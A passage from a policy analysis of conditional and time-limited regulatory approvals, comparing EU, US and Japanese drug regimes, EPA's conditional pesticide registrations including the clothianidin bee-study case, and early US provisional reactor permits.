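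The authorizations for drugs and biological products last until 29 June 2027, more than seven years after the original declaration. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page still lists the antiviral Paxlovid as approved for certain adults but only authorized for adolescents. Pfizer has until that date to obtain approval for adolescents before the authorization lapses.

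## Approvals that expire unless renewed

The COVID-19 authorizations have lasted for years partly because none of them had an end date. An approval with an expiry date ends if nobody acts, so the company has to submit evidence to keep it. Accelerated approval has no such date, so FDA has to make the case for withdrawing it. An expiry date also makes a late trial expensive for the company.

An approval can remain in force past its original expiry date without being renewed. Some laws keep an approval in force while the regulator considers a request for renewal, and others let the regulator move the date.

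### Yearly renewal in the European Union

Regulation 507/2006 lets the European Commission authorise a medicine for a serious disease before the clinical data are comprehensive. The known benefits must outweigh the risks, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data. This "conditional marketing authorisation" expires after one year unless renewed. A standard authorisation needs only one renewal, after five years (Skovlund 2024, *Fast to market vs robustness of data*).

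To renew, the company applies at least six months before its one-year authorisation expires and reports on the studies it owes. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends whether to renew, and the European Commission decides. The yearly deadline guarantees a review, but if the company applies on time, the authorisation remains valid and the product can stay on sale unless the Commission refuses renewal.

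No renewal was refused in the first ten years of the EU's conditional marketing authorisations. According to EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the European Commission granted 30 of them between 2006 and June 2016. By the end of that period, it had converted 11 into standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. RAPS (2017) identifies the two withdrawn products as pandemic flu vaccines and gives the average time to conversion as four years. None of the 17 had been conditional for more than five years.

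EMA presented this record as a success. The French drug bulletin Prescrire (2017) warned that unless EMA demanded more, patients could spend a long time exposed to drugs that do more harm than good. The figures are consistent with both views, because the committee would have revoked nothing whether it had chosen its drugs well or simply renewed every approval. The record on deadlines is more informative. OrphaNews (2017) reported that about 70% of the required studies needed no extension.

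Translarna (ataluren) was one of the 17. The Commission authorised it in 2014 for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy caused by a particular type of mutation. A larger trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the Commission renewed the authorisation and required the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, to run another. That trial showed no significant benefit in the group its main analysis focused on, although PTC pointed to a slower decline among all participants.

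In September 2023, EMA's committee recommended against renewing Translarna's authorisation, and it did so again in January 2024 after PTC requested a re-examination. The Commission declined to adopt that opinion. According to EMA (2024), the Commission wanted the committee to consider additional data from ordinary medical practice, and the committee would also take account of a recent court judgment. Action Duchenne's *PTC Therapeutics announces European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP* told families that the drug would stay available in the meantime. The committee recommended against renewal twice more, in June and October, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*. EMA's *Translarna* says the Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025 because the drug's effectiveness "has not been confirmed".

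The authorisation was valid for only one year at a time but lasted more than ten years, including 18 months after the first negative opinion. Those 18 months are about as long as the US regulator took to formally withdraw Avastin's breast cancer use and Pepaxto combined, even though European law put the burden on the company. The refusal did not end all use, and the Commission noted that individual countries could still allow access. France stopped paying for the drug in June 2025, according to Institut de Myologie's *DMD* (2025), while the British health service, which EMA's decisions no longer bind, kept it. PTC Therapeutics' *Update to the Duchenne Community* (2025) told patients that the possibility of continued treatment "speaks to its safety, benefit and lack of alternative treatments". That possibility is better evidence of a lack of alternatives than of benefit, which the committee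 had just examined.

### A five-year limit for animal drugs

American law has stricter expiry rules for animal drugs. In 2004, Congress created conditional approval for drugs that treat uncommon diseases or minor species such as sheep, fish and honeybees. In 2018, it extended conditional approval to drugs for serious conditions or unmet needs in common species, if proving that the drug works would take a complex or difficult study.

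A company seeking conditional approval for an animal drug must prove safety to the normal standard before selling it. The company needs to show only a "reasonable expectation" of effectiveness, which a pilot study or published research can support. According to FDA's *Conditional Approval Explained*, the approval lasts one year, and FDA can renew it up to four times if the company shows active progress towards full proof of effectiveness. The company must submit that proof within four and a half years, which leaves FDA six months to review it. If FDA has not granted full approval within five years, the company must stop selling the drug. While approval is conditional, vets may not prescribe the drug for uses outside the label, although they often can with fully approved drugs.

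Unlike the European rule, the US rule lets a timely renewal application keep an approval from expiring for only six months. FDA cannot keep a drug on sale beyond that by postponing a difficult decision.

*Animal Drugs* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, counted 15 conditional approvals from 2004 to September 2025. By January 2026, FDA had fully approved five of the drugs, companies had withdrawn two, and seven were still conditional. The approval of the remaining drug, Kinavet-CA1, for a skin cancer in dogs, expired in 2017.

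Four of the five conversions came in the last year of the term. FDA fully approved KBroVet, for epilepsy in dogs, on 9 January 2026, five days before its conditional approval would have ended. This timing suggests that the deadline influences companies and FDA, though the studies may also take that long.

The conditional approval of Canalevia-CA1, a drug for diarrhoea caused by chemotherapy in dogs, ends on 21 December 2026. Jaguar Health (2026), the manufacturer, announced on 23 June that it had completed its application for full approval. In the company's study, about 40% of owners whose dogs received the drug reported that the diarrhoea had completely resolved, compared with 10.5% of owners whose dogs did not. If FDA doesn't finish its review by 21 December, the drug has to leave the market even if the study is convincing.

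### Japan's time-limited approvals

Japan introduced conditional, time-limited approval in 2014 for "regenerative medical products", which include living cells and gene therapies. These products vary from batch to batch, especially when a hospital makes them from each patient's own cells, and few patients are available for trials. According to the legal test published in English by PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, the product must be "predicted" to work, and its side effects must not be so severe that they make it worthless. The approval can last up to seven years. Before it ends, the company must apply again and show that the product is effective.

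HeartSheet, a sheet of muscle cells for patients with severe heart failure, received the first such approval in September 2015. The health ministry extended the original five-year term by three years, and the manufacturer, Terumo, applied for full approval in September 2023. Citeline's *HeartSheet's Challenges And Withdrawal Hurt Japan's Cell Therapy Hopes* lists the limited number of patients for the confirmatory study among the difficulties. In July 2024, the ministry's advisory council concluded that the product's effectiveness had not been shown. It added that this did not make the original decision wrong, which is fair, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. But if the study could never have recruited enough patients, the ministry had reason to doubt from the start that it would show whether the product worked.

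Collategene, a gene therapy for leg ulcers caused by blocked arteries, received a five-year conditional approval in March 2019. Data from patients treated after approval did not reproduce the results of the earlier trials. The manufacturer, AnGes, withdrew its application for full approval, and the conditional approval lapsed in June 2024.

A third product, Stemirac, has done better. It treats spinal cord injuries with cells grown from the patient's own bone marrow. It received a seven-year approval in December 2018 based on a trial of 13 patients, 12 of whom improved by at least one grade on a standard impairment scale. The trial had no comparison group, and people with spinal injuries often recover some function without Stemirac. The health insurance system was paying about ¥15 million a dose for an uncertain benefit.

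The follow-up compared Stemirac patients with people outside the study who had not received it. There were 27 Stemirac patients and 54 comparison patients with the most severe injuries, and 63 and 125 with less severe ones. In October 2026 a ministry panel backed full approval, which the health minister said would be the first under the scheme (春夏冬, 2026, *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初*). The panel met in private, and three days later neither the ministry nor the manufacturer, Nipro, had published the results, so outsiders could not judge whether this non-randomized comparison was convincing.

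The panel decided more than nine months after the seven-year term had ended, and the product was still approved then because an application submitted in time extends approval during the review. HeartSheet also stayed approved for almost a year after its extended term ended. Still, both products that failed left the market, and the ministry did not have to prove that they were useless.

Japan extended the scheme to a newer technology in March 2026, when the ministry conditionally approved two products made from induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells. These are ordinary cells that scientists have reprogrammed so that they can develop into almost any tissue. Science Japan's *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026) calls the approvals the first of their kind in the world. One product, ReHeart, is a patch of heart muscle for severe heart failure.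 The other, Amchepry, consists of cells that surgeons transplant into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease, where the cells should produce dopamine.

Amchepry's manufacturer, Sumitomo Pharma, plans a trial at seven hospitals with two years of follow-up, according to The Nation's *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell-Based Products*. The first patient received the approved treatment in early October 2026. If the trial fails, the approval's expiry will protect future patients, but surgeons cannot simply remove the cells from people who already have them.

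*Japan's Conditional/Time-Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (2025) uses the case of HeartSheet to argue that the scheme risks committing public insurance to costly treatments of unclear value. Japan has responded by changing prices as well as reviewing evidence. According to reports linked from Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*, the council on insurance prices in November 2025 backed halving one part of the profit allowance for these products, and new pricing rules followed in January. An industry group warned that the rules could discourage research. But a lower price during the conditional period gives companies a reason to finish their studies early if the price rises afterwards.

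### Interim permissions that lasted for decades

In July 1960, Congress began to require proof of safety for colour additives. About 200 colours were already in food, drugs and cosmetics, so Congress placed them on a provisional list due to close after two and a half years. But the law let FDA postpone the closing date while companies completed their studies, and FDA did so repeatedly.

Red No. 2, a widely used food dye, stayed on the provisional list until 1976, when FDA removed it after a rat study suggested it might cause cancer. The next year FDA ordered new animal studies of 31 other colours, because the old ones no longer met scientific standards, and postponed the expiry date again. Critics sued over later postponements, but a divided federal appeals court upheld them in 1982. FDA made its last decisions on the dyes themselves in 1990. Most "lakes", the insoluble forms of dyes that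 manufacturers use to coat tablets and sweets, were still provisional in 2025.

FDA's interim permission for brominated vegetable oil had no expiry date. Drinks companies used the oil to stop citrus flavouring from floating to the surface. In 1970, after animal studies raised doubts about the oil, FDA took it off the list of substances generally recognised as safe. It then allowed up to 15 parts per million in fruit-flavoured drinks, pending more research. This permission was meant to be temporary, but the public drank the oil under it for 54 years. FDA revoked it in 2024, after studies in rats found effects on the thyroid, and gave companies a year to comply. By then few people had much to lose from a ban, because most large drinks companies had already replaced the oil and California had voted to ban it.

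### What makes an expiry date hold

| Regime | What keeps the product on sale | Can it outlast its term? |
|---|---|---|
| EU conditional authorisation | A yearly application and progress on the required studies | Yes, through repeated renewals and while a decision is pending |
| US conditional approval of animal drugs | Active progress each year, then full proof | No, it ends after five years |
| Japan's time-limited approval | An application with evidence of effectiveness | Yes, by extension or during the final review |
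| US provisional list of colours | FDA's decision to postpone the closing date | Yes, without a fixed limit |
| Interim use of brominated vegetable oil | Nothing | It had no term |

The American time limit on conditional approvals for animal drugs is the firmest of these because only Congress can extend it. By contrast, the agency could extend the provisional list of colours itself by changing a date, and so avoid facing angry manufacturers. Provisional licences for some American reactors also outlasted their terms, because applying on time kept them in force.

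Both the EU and FDA's animal drug centre will renew an approval if the company shows progress, but a company can make progress for years without reaching a conclusive result. Only FDA limits how long it can keep renewing on this basis. The US Department of Agriculture, which licenses animal vaccines, applies a similar "reasonable expectation" test but has no legal time limit. Its officials told GAO that, in special circumstances, a company may hold a conditional licence indefinitely with yearly renewals.

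Expiry is also easier to enforce when few people depend on the product. Nipro expected Stemirac to reach only 249 patients in its best year, and no large group relied on HeartSheet. Neither Japan's regime nor the one for animal medicines has had to remove a product as widely used as Rezdiffra, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from the rules. Few patients took Translarna, but their disease was fatal and their families were organised, and ending its approval took 18 months.

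### When the study is late

A strict deadline can force a useful product off the market because its study is late. Seven of the eight animal drug companies that GAO interviewed said five years was too short. Some diseases progress slowly, and companies must stop collecting data early enough to write their reports and file them six months before the five years end. For some drugs, the obstacle is outside the company's control. In September 2025, FDA conditionally approved Dectomax-CA1 against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living cattle. Because the United States had eradicated the fly, nobody could test the drug there on naturally infested animals.

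Vets also warned that when an approval lapses, compounding pharmacies may start selling unapproved versions of the drug. Expiry would then replace a product of known quality with a less reliable one. GAO recommended that Congress consider a longer limit.

Companies have an interest in more time, and GAO did not choose a representative sample. Of the eight conditional approvals that had ended, only one had expired. That count leaves out drugs that companies never developed because of the deadline, and FDA has conditionally approved no drugs for minor species since 2018. But companies also blamed small markets and the cost of meeting manufacturing standards, which a longer deadline wouldn't change.

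In the earlier worked example, early use gains an expected 2 a year, and use after the study gains 8. Suppose the approval expires when the study still has a year to run. Extending it gains 2 over that year. But if the company then takes an extra year because it is no longer in a hurry, the public gains 4 over the two years, instead of the 8 it would have gained if the approval had expired and the study had finished on time. The extension does more harm than good if it delays the study by more than four months.

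This assumes the company would finish the study without any sales. A small company might run out of money and abandon it, and strict expiry would then keep a good product off the market permanently. Congress allowed early sales of animal drugs partly to help companies recover their costs. The case for an extension is strongest when the company has already enrolled all the animals or patients it needs and is waiting only for results, because little of the study is left for it to delay.

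## EPA conditional registration of pesticides and the clothianidin case

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. The company normally submits all the required studies before EPA decides whether the product will cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", weighing environmental harm against economic and social benefits. Section 3(c)(7) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets EPA register some pesticides while studies are still missing. Unlike conditional approvals of animal drugs, these registrations rarely expire automatically, so EPA has to notice that a study is missing and decide to act.

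### Three kinds of conditional registration

GAO's *Pesticides* (2013), an audit of the system, sets out the three situations in which the law allows this:

- The product is identical or substantially similar to a pesticide already on sale.
- The company wants to add a new use, such as another crop, to a registered pesticide.
- The product contains a new active ingredient, one that no registered pesticide contains.

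In the first two situations, EPA must find that approving the product would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable adverse effects. This is fairly easy to judge because EPA can compare the product with an existing one. For example, if EPA has asked a weedkiller's maker for a new study, keeping a copy of that weedkiller off the market would protect hardly anyone while the original stays on sale.

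EPA has no such comparison for a new active ingredient. It may register one conditionally only if it imposed the data requirement too recently for the company to have done the study. It must also find that use of the pesticide will not cause unreasonable adverse effects while the company produces the data, and that this use is in the public interest. The registration should last only as long as the company reasonably needs to produce the data, usually one to four years. The company can ask for more time or a waiver. If it misses the deadline, EPA can cancel the registration but doesn't have to.

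The first finding requires EPA to predict a chemical's effects before it has the results of the study it ordered to determine them. This is easier to defend when the study will be quick and the chemical soon breaks down, but the clothianidin study was slow and the chemical breaks down slowly.

### A study instead of a warning

Clothianidin is a neonicotinoid, one of a group of insecticides that plants absorb. Farmers plant seeds coated with it, and the chemical spreads through the growing crop and protects it from insects. Traces also reach the nectar and pollen that bees collect.

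Bayer CropScience wanted to sell clothianidin as Poncho 600, a seed treatment for corn and canola (oilseed rape). In a February risk assessment, EPA (2003) warned that the treatment could poison honeybees and other pollinators, and asked for tests of its long-term effects on hives, including queens and larvae. The chemical's half-life in fields ranged from 277 to 1,386 days, so it could remain in the soil for years after a farmer stopped using it.

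EPA's scientists had also suggested a label warning that residues in nectar and pollen might endanger larvae and eventually the hive. In April they changed their advice and proposed a conditional registration "contingent on" a long-term hive study, according to an addendum quoted in *Chronology of a core required study for clothianidin 2003-2010*, by the anti-pesticide campaign groups Beyond Pesticides and Pesticide Action Network North America. The scientists put off the warning until they had reviewed that study. EPA registered Poncho 600 on 30 May 2003.

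EPA therefore let the product onto the market with neither the evidence nor the warning. The warning might not have protected bees much, though it would have told beekeepers what EPA's scientists suspected. In a later memo on other uses of the chemical, *Clothianidin Registration of New Products and New Uses of Sepresto 75WS*, EPA's Vaughan (2009) doubted that bee warnings could reduce the hazard from seed and soil treatments on some crops. A farmer can avoid spraying while bees are feeding, but can't keep the insecticide out of a treated plant's pollen.

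### The canola trial

EPA's scientists proposed that Bayer submit a draft plan within 60 days and the finished study by December 2004. Bayer sent the draft at the end of September 2003, about two months late. It asked for an extension to May 2005, because canola would not bloom until July and the researchers needed to follow the colonies for about 130 days. EPA took more than five months to comment on the draft. In *EFED Review of Bayer CropScience's Draft Protocol of a Honeybee Field Study*, the EPA biologist Patrick (2004) did not oppose the extension and preferred losing another growing season to rushing the study. This was sensible scientific advice, but Bayer could sell the product throughout the delay.

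While the hive study was pending, EPA considered requests to use clothianidin more widely. EPA (2004) assessed its use on turf, tobacco, apples, pears and ornamental plants, and EPA (2005) assessed its use on potatoes, grapes, and sorghum and cotton seeds. Both times, EPA's scientists expected that spraying clothianidin on blooming plants would harm bees. The 2005 assessment also noted that EPA had not received a study, required in 2003, of how clothianidin breaks down in water. The study was still missing as of EPA's November 2010 assessment.

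Researchers at the University of Guelph in Ontario ran the Bayer-sponsored hive trial in the summer of 2005. At each of four sites, they planted one hectare of canola with treated seed and another with untreated seed, at least 250 metres apart. They placed four colonies in the middle of each field for three weeks of bloom, using 32 colonies in all. They then moved the hives to an apiary about 35 kilometres away and watched them for another 109 days.

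The two groups of colonies did about equally well. They gained similar weight, and colonies beside treated canola produced an average of 45.3 kg of honey, compared with 44.7 kg for those beside untreated canola. More than three-quarters of the samples of honey, nectar, pollen and wax contained no detectable clothianidin. The highest concentration, in pollen, was 2.59 parts per billion, about an eighth of the 20 parts per billion that earlier work had found harmless. Two colonies from each group died over the winter.

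The Guelph researchers completed their report in August 2006. In November 2007, four and a half years after the registration, *Review of Data Package DP336888 for Clothianidin, PC Code 044309* (Vaughan, 2007) accepted the study as scientifically sound and found that it met EPA's guideline for field tests on bees.

### What the design could not show

In late 2010, EPA downgraded the study from "acceptable" to "supplemental". DeCant (2010), in *Reclassification of MRID 46907801/46907802 Data Package 336888 for Clothianidin, PC Code 044309*, explained that the fields were too close together. Bees can forage up to 6 kilometres from the hive, and the fields at each site were only a few hundred metres apart. Two of 23 backup nectar samples from the control colonies contained clothianidin, so some of those bees had probably visited the treated canola. Bees from the treated fields had probably visited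 untreated flowers too, which would have reduced their exposure.

Both kinds of mixing make it harder to detect harm. Suppose the bees in treated fields gathered half their food from treated canola, and the control bees gathered a tenth of theirs from it. The trial would have compared half the intended exposure with a tenth of it, instead of full exposure with none. It could easily have missed harm that appears only at higher exposures, such as those in a region where farmers plant treated canola for miles around.

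EPA knew about this risk before the trial began. In February 2004 EPA scientist Christine Cairns, whose comments Patrick attached to the official reply, warned that bees might leave a canola field for others once its flowers ran low, which could contaminate the comparison. Cairns and Patrick both asked for eight fields instead of Bayer's planned six, and the researchers used eight. Patrick also asked for a map of all other forage within 10 kilometres and for counts of dead bees twice a day. The researchers counted about once a week, which gave birds and insects more time to carry the bodies away.

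The beekeeper Tom Theobald, in *Tom Theobald Comments On EPA Response To Leaked Clothianidin Memo*, called the study a farce and calculated that the test plots covered 0.0008 of the bees' foraging area. One hectare is about that fraction of a circle with a 2-kilometre radius. But bees don't forage evenly. The test hives stood among blooming canola, and the researchers checked under a microscope that the bees were collecting its pollen. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that three weeks beside one small treated field did little visible harm to a colony. However, EPA had wanted to know about long-term exposure, which the trial could not measure well.

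### EPA's defence and the 2012 petition

On 8 December 2010, the National Honey Bee Advisory Board and others (2010) asked EPA to stop the use of clothianidin, saying that the agency had downgraded the study to "unacceptable for purposes of registration". EPA had instead classified it as "supplemental", the grade for a study that gives sound information but does not follow the whole guideline. The groups were still close to right on the main point, because EPA's November assessment had concluded that the study did not satisfy the guideline and that "another field study is needed". EPA's *Index of Cleared Science Reviews for Clothianidin (Pc Code 044309)* lists two further reviews of the study that December, and the study remained supplemental.

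Beyond Pesticides and Pesticide Action Network North America also argued that EPA had no legal authority to allow the pesticide's use without the required data. That claim is too strong, since section 3(c)(7) allows this for a limited time. After that time runs out, EPA may cancel the registration but is not required to.

EPA replied in early 2011 in a letter that Theobald reprinted with angry comments. Steven Bradbury, who ran EPA's pesticide office, wrote that the assessment of clothianidin rested on 34 studies and not on this one trial, so downgrading the trial did not change the conclusion. He described clothianidin as generally less dangerous to farm workers, fish and wildlife than the organophosphates it could replace, which are themselves very toxic to bees. He added that EPA knew of no data that reasonably showed higher colony losses from long-term exposure.

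The comparison with organophosphates is a good argument for having registered clothianidin. The lack of evidence of colony losses is a weaker argument, because EPA had ordered the hive study to look for that kind of harm and its own scientists had found the study inadequate. Bayer told GAO that farmers needed clothianidin against pests that resisted other insecticides. Campaigners blamed the chemical for bee deaths in 2008, but Bayer attributed them to several causes, including incorrect application.

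In March 2012, beekeepers and campaign groups petitioned EPA to suspend clothianidin immediately as an "imminent hazard". EPA (2012) refused that July. The law allows an emergency suspension only if serious, imminent harm is substantially likely, and EPA saw no proof that clothianidin was causing or would cause large falls in bee numbers, honey production or pollination. EPA invited public comment on the petition's other request, for ordinary cancellation, and promised to answer it later.

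EPA probably applied the emergency test correctly, but the burden of proof had shifted since 2003, when Bayer had to produce evidence because EPA's scientists were unsure that hives would be safe. Under the emergency test in 2012, the beekeepers had to show that serious harm was likely, and there was still no adequate hive study for them to cite.

It is also unclear whether EPA ever enforced the original condition. In its *Petition for Interim Administrative Review of Neonicotinoid Pesticides* (2014), the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) complains that EPA's status list of April 2014 still marked the pollinator test "satisfied". NRDC is an environmental group that opposes these chemicals, but its account fits Bradbury's letter, in which he wrote that Bayer had "addressed this requirement" with the downgraded study.

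### Clothianidin in Europe and the United States

The European Union first restricted clothianidin in 2013. According to EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, the restrictions banned treating seeds or soil with it for crops attractive to bees and for most cereals, with exceptions for greenhouses and winter cereals. In 2018 the EU extended the ban to all outdoor uses. The manufacturers then withdrew their application to renew the approval, which expired in January 2019. A regulation adopted in 2023 scheduled a cut in permitted residues in food, including imports, to the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure, effective March 2026.

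In the United States, EPA began a new review of clothianidin in 2011. EPA (2020) proposed cancelling its use on bulb vegetables, such as onions, but leaving most other uses in place. EPA had not made a final decision by early 2025, and clothianidin was still registered. The European approval had an expiry date, which partly explains why the outcome in Europe was different.

### The GAO audit

In 2010 an environmental group accused EPA of overusing conditional registration and of losing track of studies that companies still had to submit. At the request of a member of Congress, auditors at GAO investigated for almost two years. They tried to determine how many conditional registrations EPA had granted and on what grounds, and whether EPA had received and reviewed the missing data, but EPA's records were too poor for them to do either.

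EPA's database listed 16,156 active registrations, of which 11,205, or 69%, were conditional. EPA knew the conditional count was too high. Staff had no way to change a registration in the database from conditional to unconditional once a company had supplied its data. They had also used the term for registrations that only required a change to the product's label, which are not conditional under the law. Someone would have had to read the paper file on every product to find the true number.

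The group's claim that most registrations were conditional relied on faulty EPA data, and the true share was probably much lower. The group's complaint about tracking was correct. EPA's 20 product managers were each responsible for about 800 registrations. They had no written guidance on tracking these and used spreadsheets, reminders, handwritten notes and memory.

GAO found examples of what this system missed. The maker of foramsulfuron, a pesticide that EPA registered in 2002, owed two studies of its effects on plants by December 2004. In 2012, EPA discovered that neither had arrived, and that nobody had reviewed a study of how acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid like clothianidin, affects honeybees. Acetamiprid's maker had submitted that study in 2001, before EPA granted the conditional registration.

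EPA officials replied that companies usually met their conditions. They had checked 544 registrations from 2004 to 2010 and concluded that companies had completed 96% of the required actions on time. GAO could not verify this figure, partly because EPA could not find some of the supporting documents. The officials could not remember any case in which the follow-up data had led them to cancel a registration. Like the EU's unbroken record of renewals, the apparent lack of cancellations could reflect either good decisions or lax review.

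GAO had warned EPA about the same problem in 1986, when staff could identify missing studies only by searching files by hand. EPA said it was developing an automated system. In 1992 GAO found that EPA had spent $14 million on data systems over three years and still could not easily assemble reliable information on older pesticides under review. A contractor reported in 2007 that staff had built their own tracking systems because the official one did not meet their needs.

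EPA agreed with the recommendations of the 2013 audit. It had already started checking all 16,000 files by hand, and it introduced new codes and training so that staff would stop misusing the term. By June 2024, 38 years after the first warning, it could show GAO an automated tracking system.

### Late, inadequate and untracked data

The failures with foramsulfuron, clothianidin and acetamiprid call for different remedies. Foramsulfuron's plant studies were late. EPA received the trial of clothianidin on canola, but it did not settle the question. EPA had the acetamiprid study all along but did not know that the study still needed review.

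An expiry date or a fine can speed up a late study, but neither would have helped much with the clothianidin trial. Bayer could have met a strict deadline with the same design, and a tighter deadline might have made the design worse. Before allowing sales, EPA could have required fields much farther apart and stated what degree of contamination would make the trial invalid. Bayer would then have had to repeat an invalid trial to keep its registration.

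EPA can't enforce a deadline if it doesn't know that the deadline has passed, though better records would not improve a study or make a company finish it. The health department's inspector general could count how many accelerated drug approvals had overdue trials, even though FDA had often done little about them, but GAO could not make the equivalent count for pesticides. Tracking is also the easiest of the three problems to fix, since it requires someone to keep a current list of studies, due dates and reviews.

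### Harm outside the required data

In August 2010, EPA conditionally registered the active ingredient of Imprelis, a DuPont weedkiller for use around places such as office buildings. EPA considered the existing studies adequate but asked for two more, on toxicity and reproduction, to confirm its conclusions. The next summer, several states reported injured evergreens, especially Norway spruces and white pines. DuPont warned professional users in June 2011 and suspended sales on 4 August. A week later, EPA ordered DuPont to stop selling Imprelis.

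The missing studies of toxicity and reproduction would probably not have revealed that Imprelis damages spruces, so EPA could have waited for both, granted a full registration and seen the same trees injured. The case is therefore a poor example of conditional registration letting EPA rush products past legal safeguards, although a critic cited it to GAO as such. It is better evidence that required studies cover only the harms somebody thought to test for, so regulators also need reports from people who use the product.

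Those reports worked well for Imprelis, partly because the damage was easy to see and to connect with a recent treatment. A beekeeper who loses a colony, by contrast, has to consider parasites, disease, hunger and several pesticides. EPA also had a faster legal route with Imprelis, because it can order a company to stop selling a product that violates the law and had reason to believe the Imprelis label was misleading. For clothianidin, EPA maintained that Bayer had not violated the law.

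### Nanosilver in court

Opponents had more success when they challenged EPA's findings directly. In December 2011, EPA conditionally registered AGS-20, a textile preservative made by the Swiss company HeiQ. It contains nanosilver, particles of silver so small that they may behave differently from ordinary silver. EPA gave HeiQ four years to submit studies of the risks to workers, consumers and the environment. NRDC sued EPA over the registration.

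In November 2013, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned part of the registration. EPA had estimated a "margin of exposure", the ratio of a safety benchmark dose from animal tests to the dose a person might receive. Under EPA's own rule, a margin of 1,000 or less was a cause for concern. The margin for toddlers who wore and chewed fabric coated with AGS-20 was exactly 1,000, yet EPA had found no cause for concern. The court rejected NRDC's other main argument, that EPA should have based its estimate on infants instead of toddlers.

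In May 2017, the same court struck down the conditional registration of another nanosilver product, made by Nanosilva, because EPA had not supported its finding that the product was in the public interest. EPA had reasoned that the product would reduce silver entering the environment because it used less silver than older preservatives. This would be true only if manufacturers switched to it from the older products and did not also add it to goods that had previously contained no silver. EPA had no evidence for either assumption.

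In both cases, NRDC had to show only that EPA's findings lacked support, not that nanosilver had harmed anyone. This was a much easier task than the one facing the beekeepers in 2012. But each case took about two years, and a court can only judge whether the agency had adequate reasons for its decision and can't supply the missing studies.

By June 2024, EPA had told GAO that it no longer used conditional registration for new active ingredients, though it still considered the option important for new uses and new products. The number of conditional registrations had begun to fall after autumn 2010, when managers began meeting quarterly to check whether proposed conditional registrations met the legal test and whether EPA needed the extra data. Part of the decline came from relabeling, because EPA stopped counting some routine studies as grounds for conditional status if a company could do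 them only after registration, such as tests of how well the commercial product keeps in storage.

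## Provisional licences and interim safety criteria for US reactors

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors until 1975, let companies build a reactor before they had shown that it would be safe to run, much as EPA let companies sell some pesticides before it had all the studies. A reactor without fuel exposes nobody to radiation, so construction put only the company's money at risk. The danger to the public was that the AEC would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the reactor was finished.

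### A permit to build and a licence to operate

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to find that the reactor would adequately protect public health and safety before granting the licence. The act did not specify what the AEC had to find before granting the construction permit, so the agency wrote a regulation, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). A company that could not yet supply all the technical information had to explain why, list what was missing and estimate when it would be ready. The AEC could then issue a provisional permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk. It judged the actual design only when the company applied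 to operate the reactor.

The AEC had a technical reason for licensing reactors in two steps. Walker (2000) explains in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* that reactor designs were too new and varied for general standards, and that the two steps gave researchers time to settle safety questions during construction. But Congress had also told the AEC to promote nuclear power, and some members thought Britain and the Soviet Union were pulling ahead. In Walker's account, officials were more confident that scientists would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

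### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, would be a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium. Fast breeders produce more nuclear fuel than they consume. The AEC's small experimental breeder, EBR-I, had partly melted the previous November. Its nuclear reaction had sped up as the core grew hotter, and nobody had clearly established why.

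The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the plan in June. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* reports that the committee found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor would be safe at that site. The committee wanted experiments to show that the reaction would slow down as the core heated, and that molten fuel could not collect and restart the reaction with enough force to break the containment building. It also wanted the AEC to put more effort into EBR-II, a larger experimental breeder that was still being designed.

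Harvey Brooks, who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of its more optimistic members. He expected the experiments to answer the committee's questions, but he thought the lack of a prototype was a serious argument against a licence. He wrote that a prototype mainly protects against problems the designers did not anticipate, which can be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

AEC staff replied that PRDC had agreed to do many of the tests and that the answers would probably arrive in time. In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three to one. Commissioner Harold Vance acknowledged that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". At his urging, the AEC stressed that the permit was conditional. PRDC would get an operating licence only if its final report gave reasonable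 assurance that the reactor would not endanger the public.

The AEC handled the dispute badly. In June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told a congressional committee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the agency was still considering the permit. The AEC offered the experts' letter to its congressional oversight committee only with a request to keep it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor. In 1957, Congress required that such reports be made public and that every reactor application receive a hearing.

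### Sunk investment

Three trade unions challenged the permit, arguing that "construction would cause operation, and operation would cause injury", as the D.C. Circuit summarised it in *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (1960). The court ruled that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 1961. Justice William Brennan held for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step process in which the definitive finding could come later. In 1954 industry witnesses had complained that a company might spend large sums on a reactor and then be unable to run it, but Congress had left the bill unchanged. PRDC was therefore building at its own risk. Both PRDC and the government conceded that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment when deciding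 on the operating licence.

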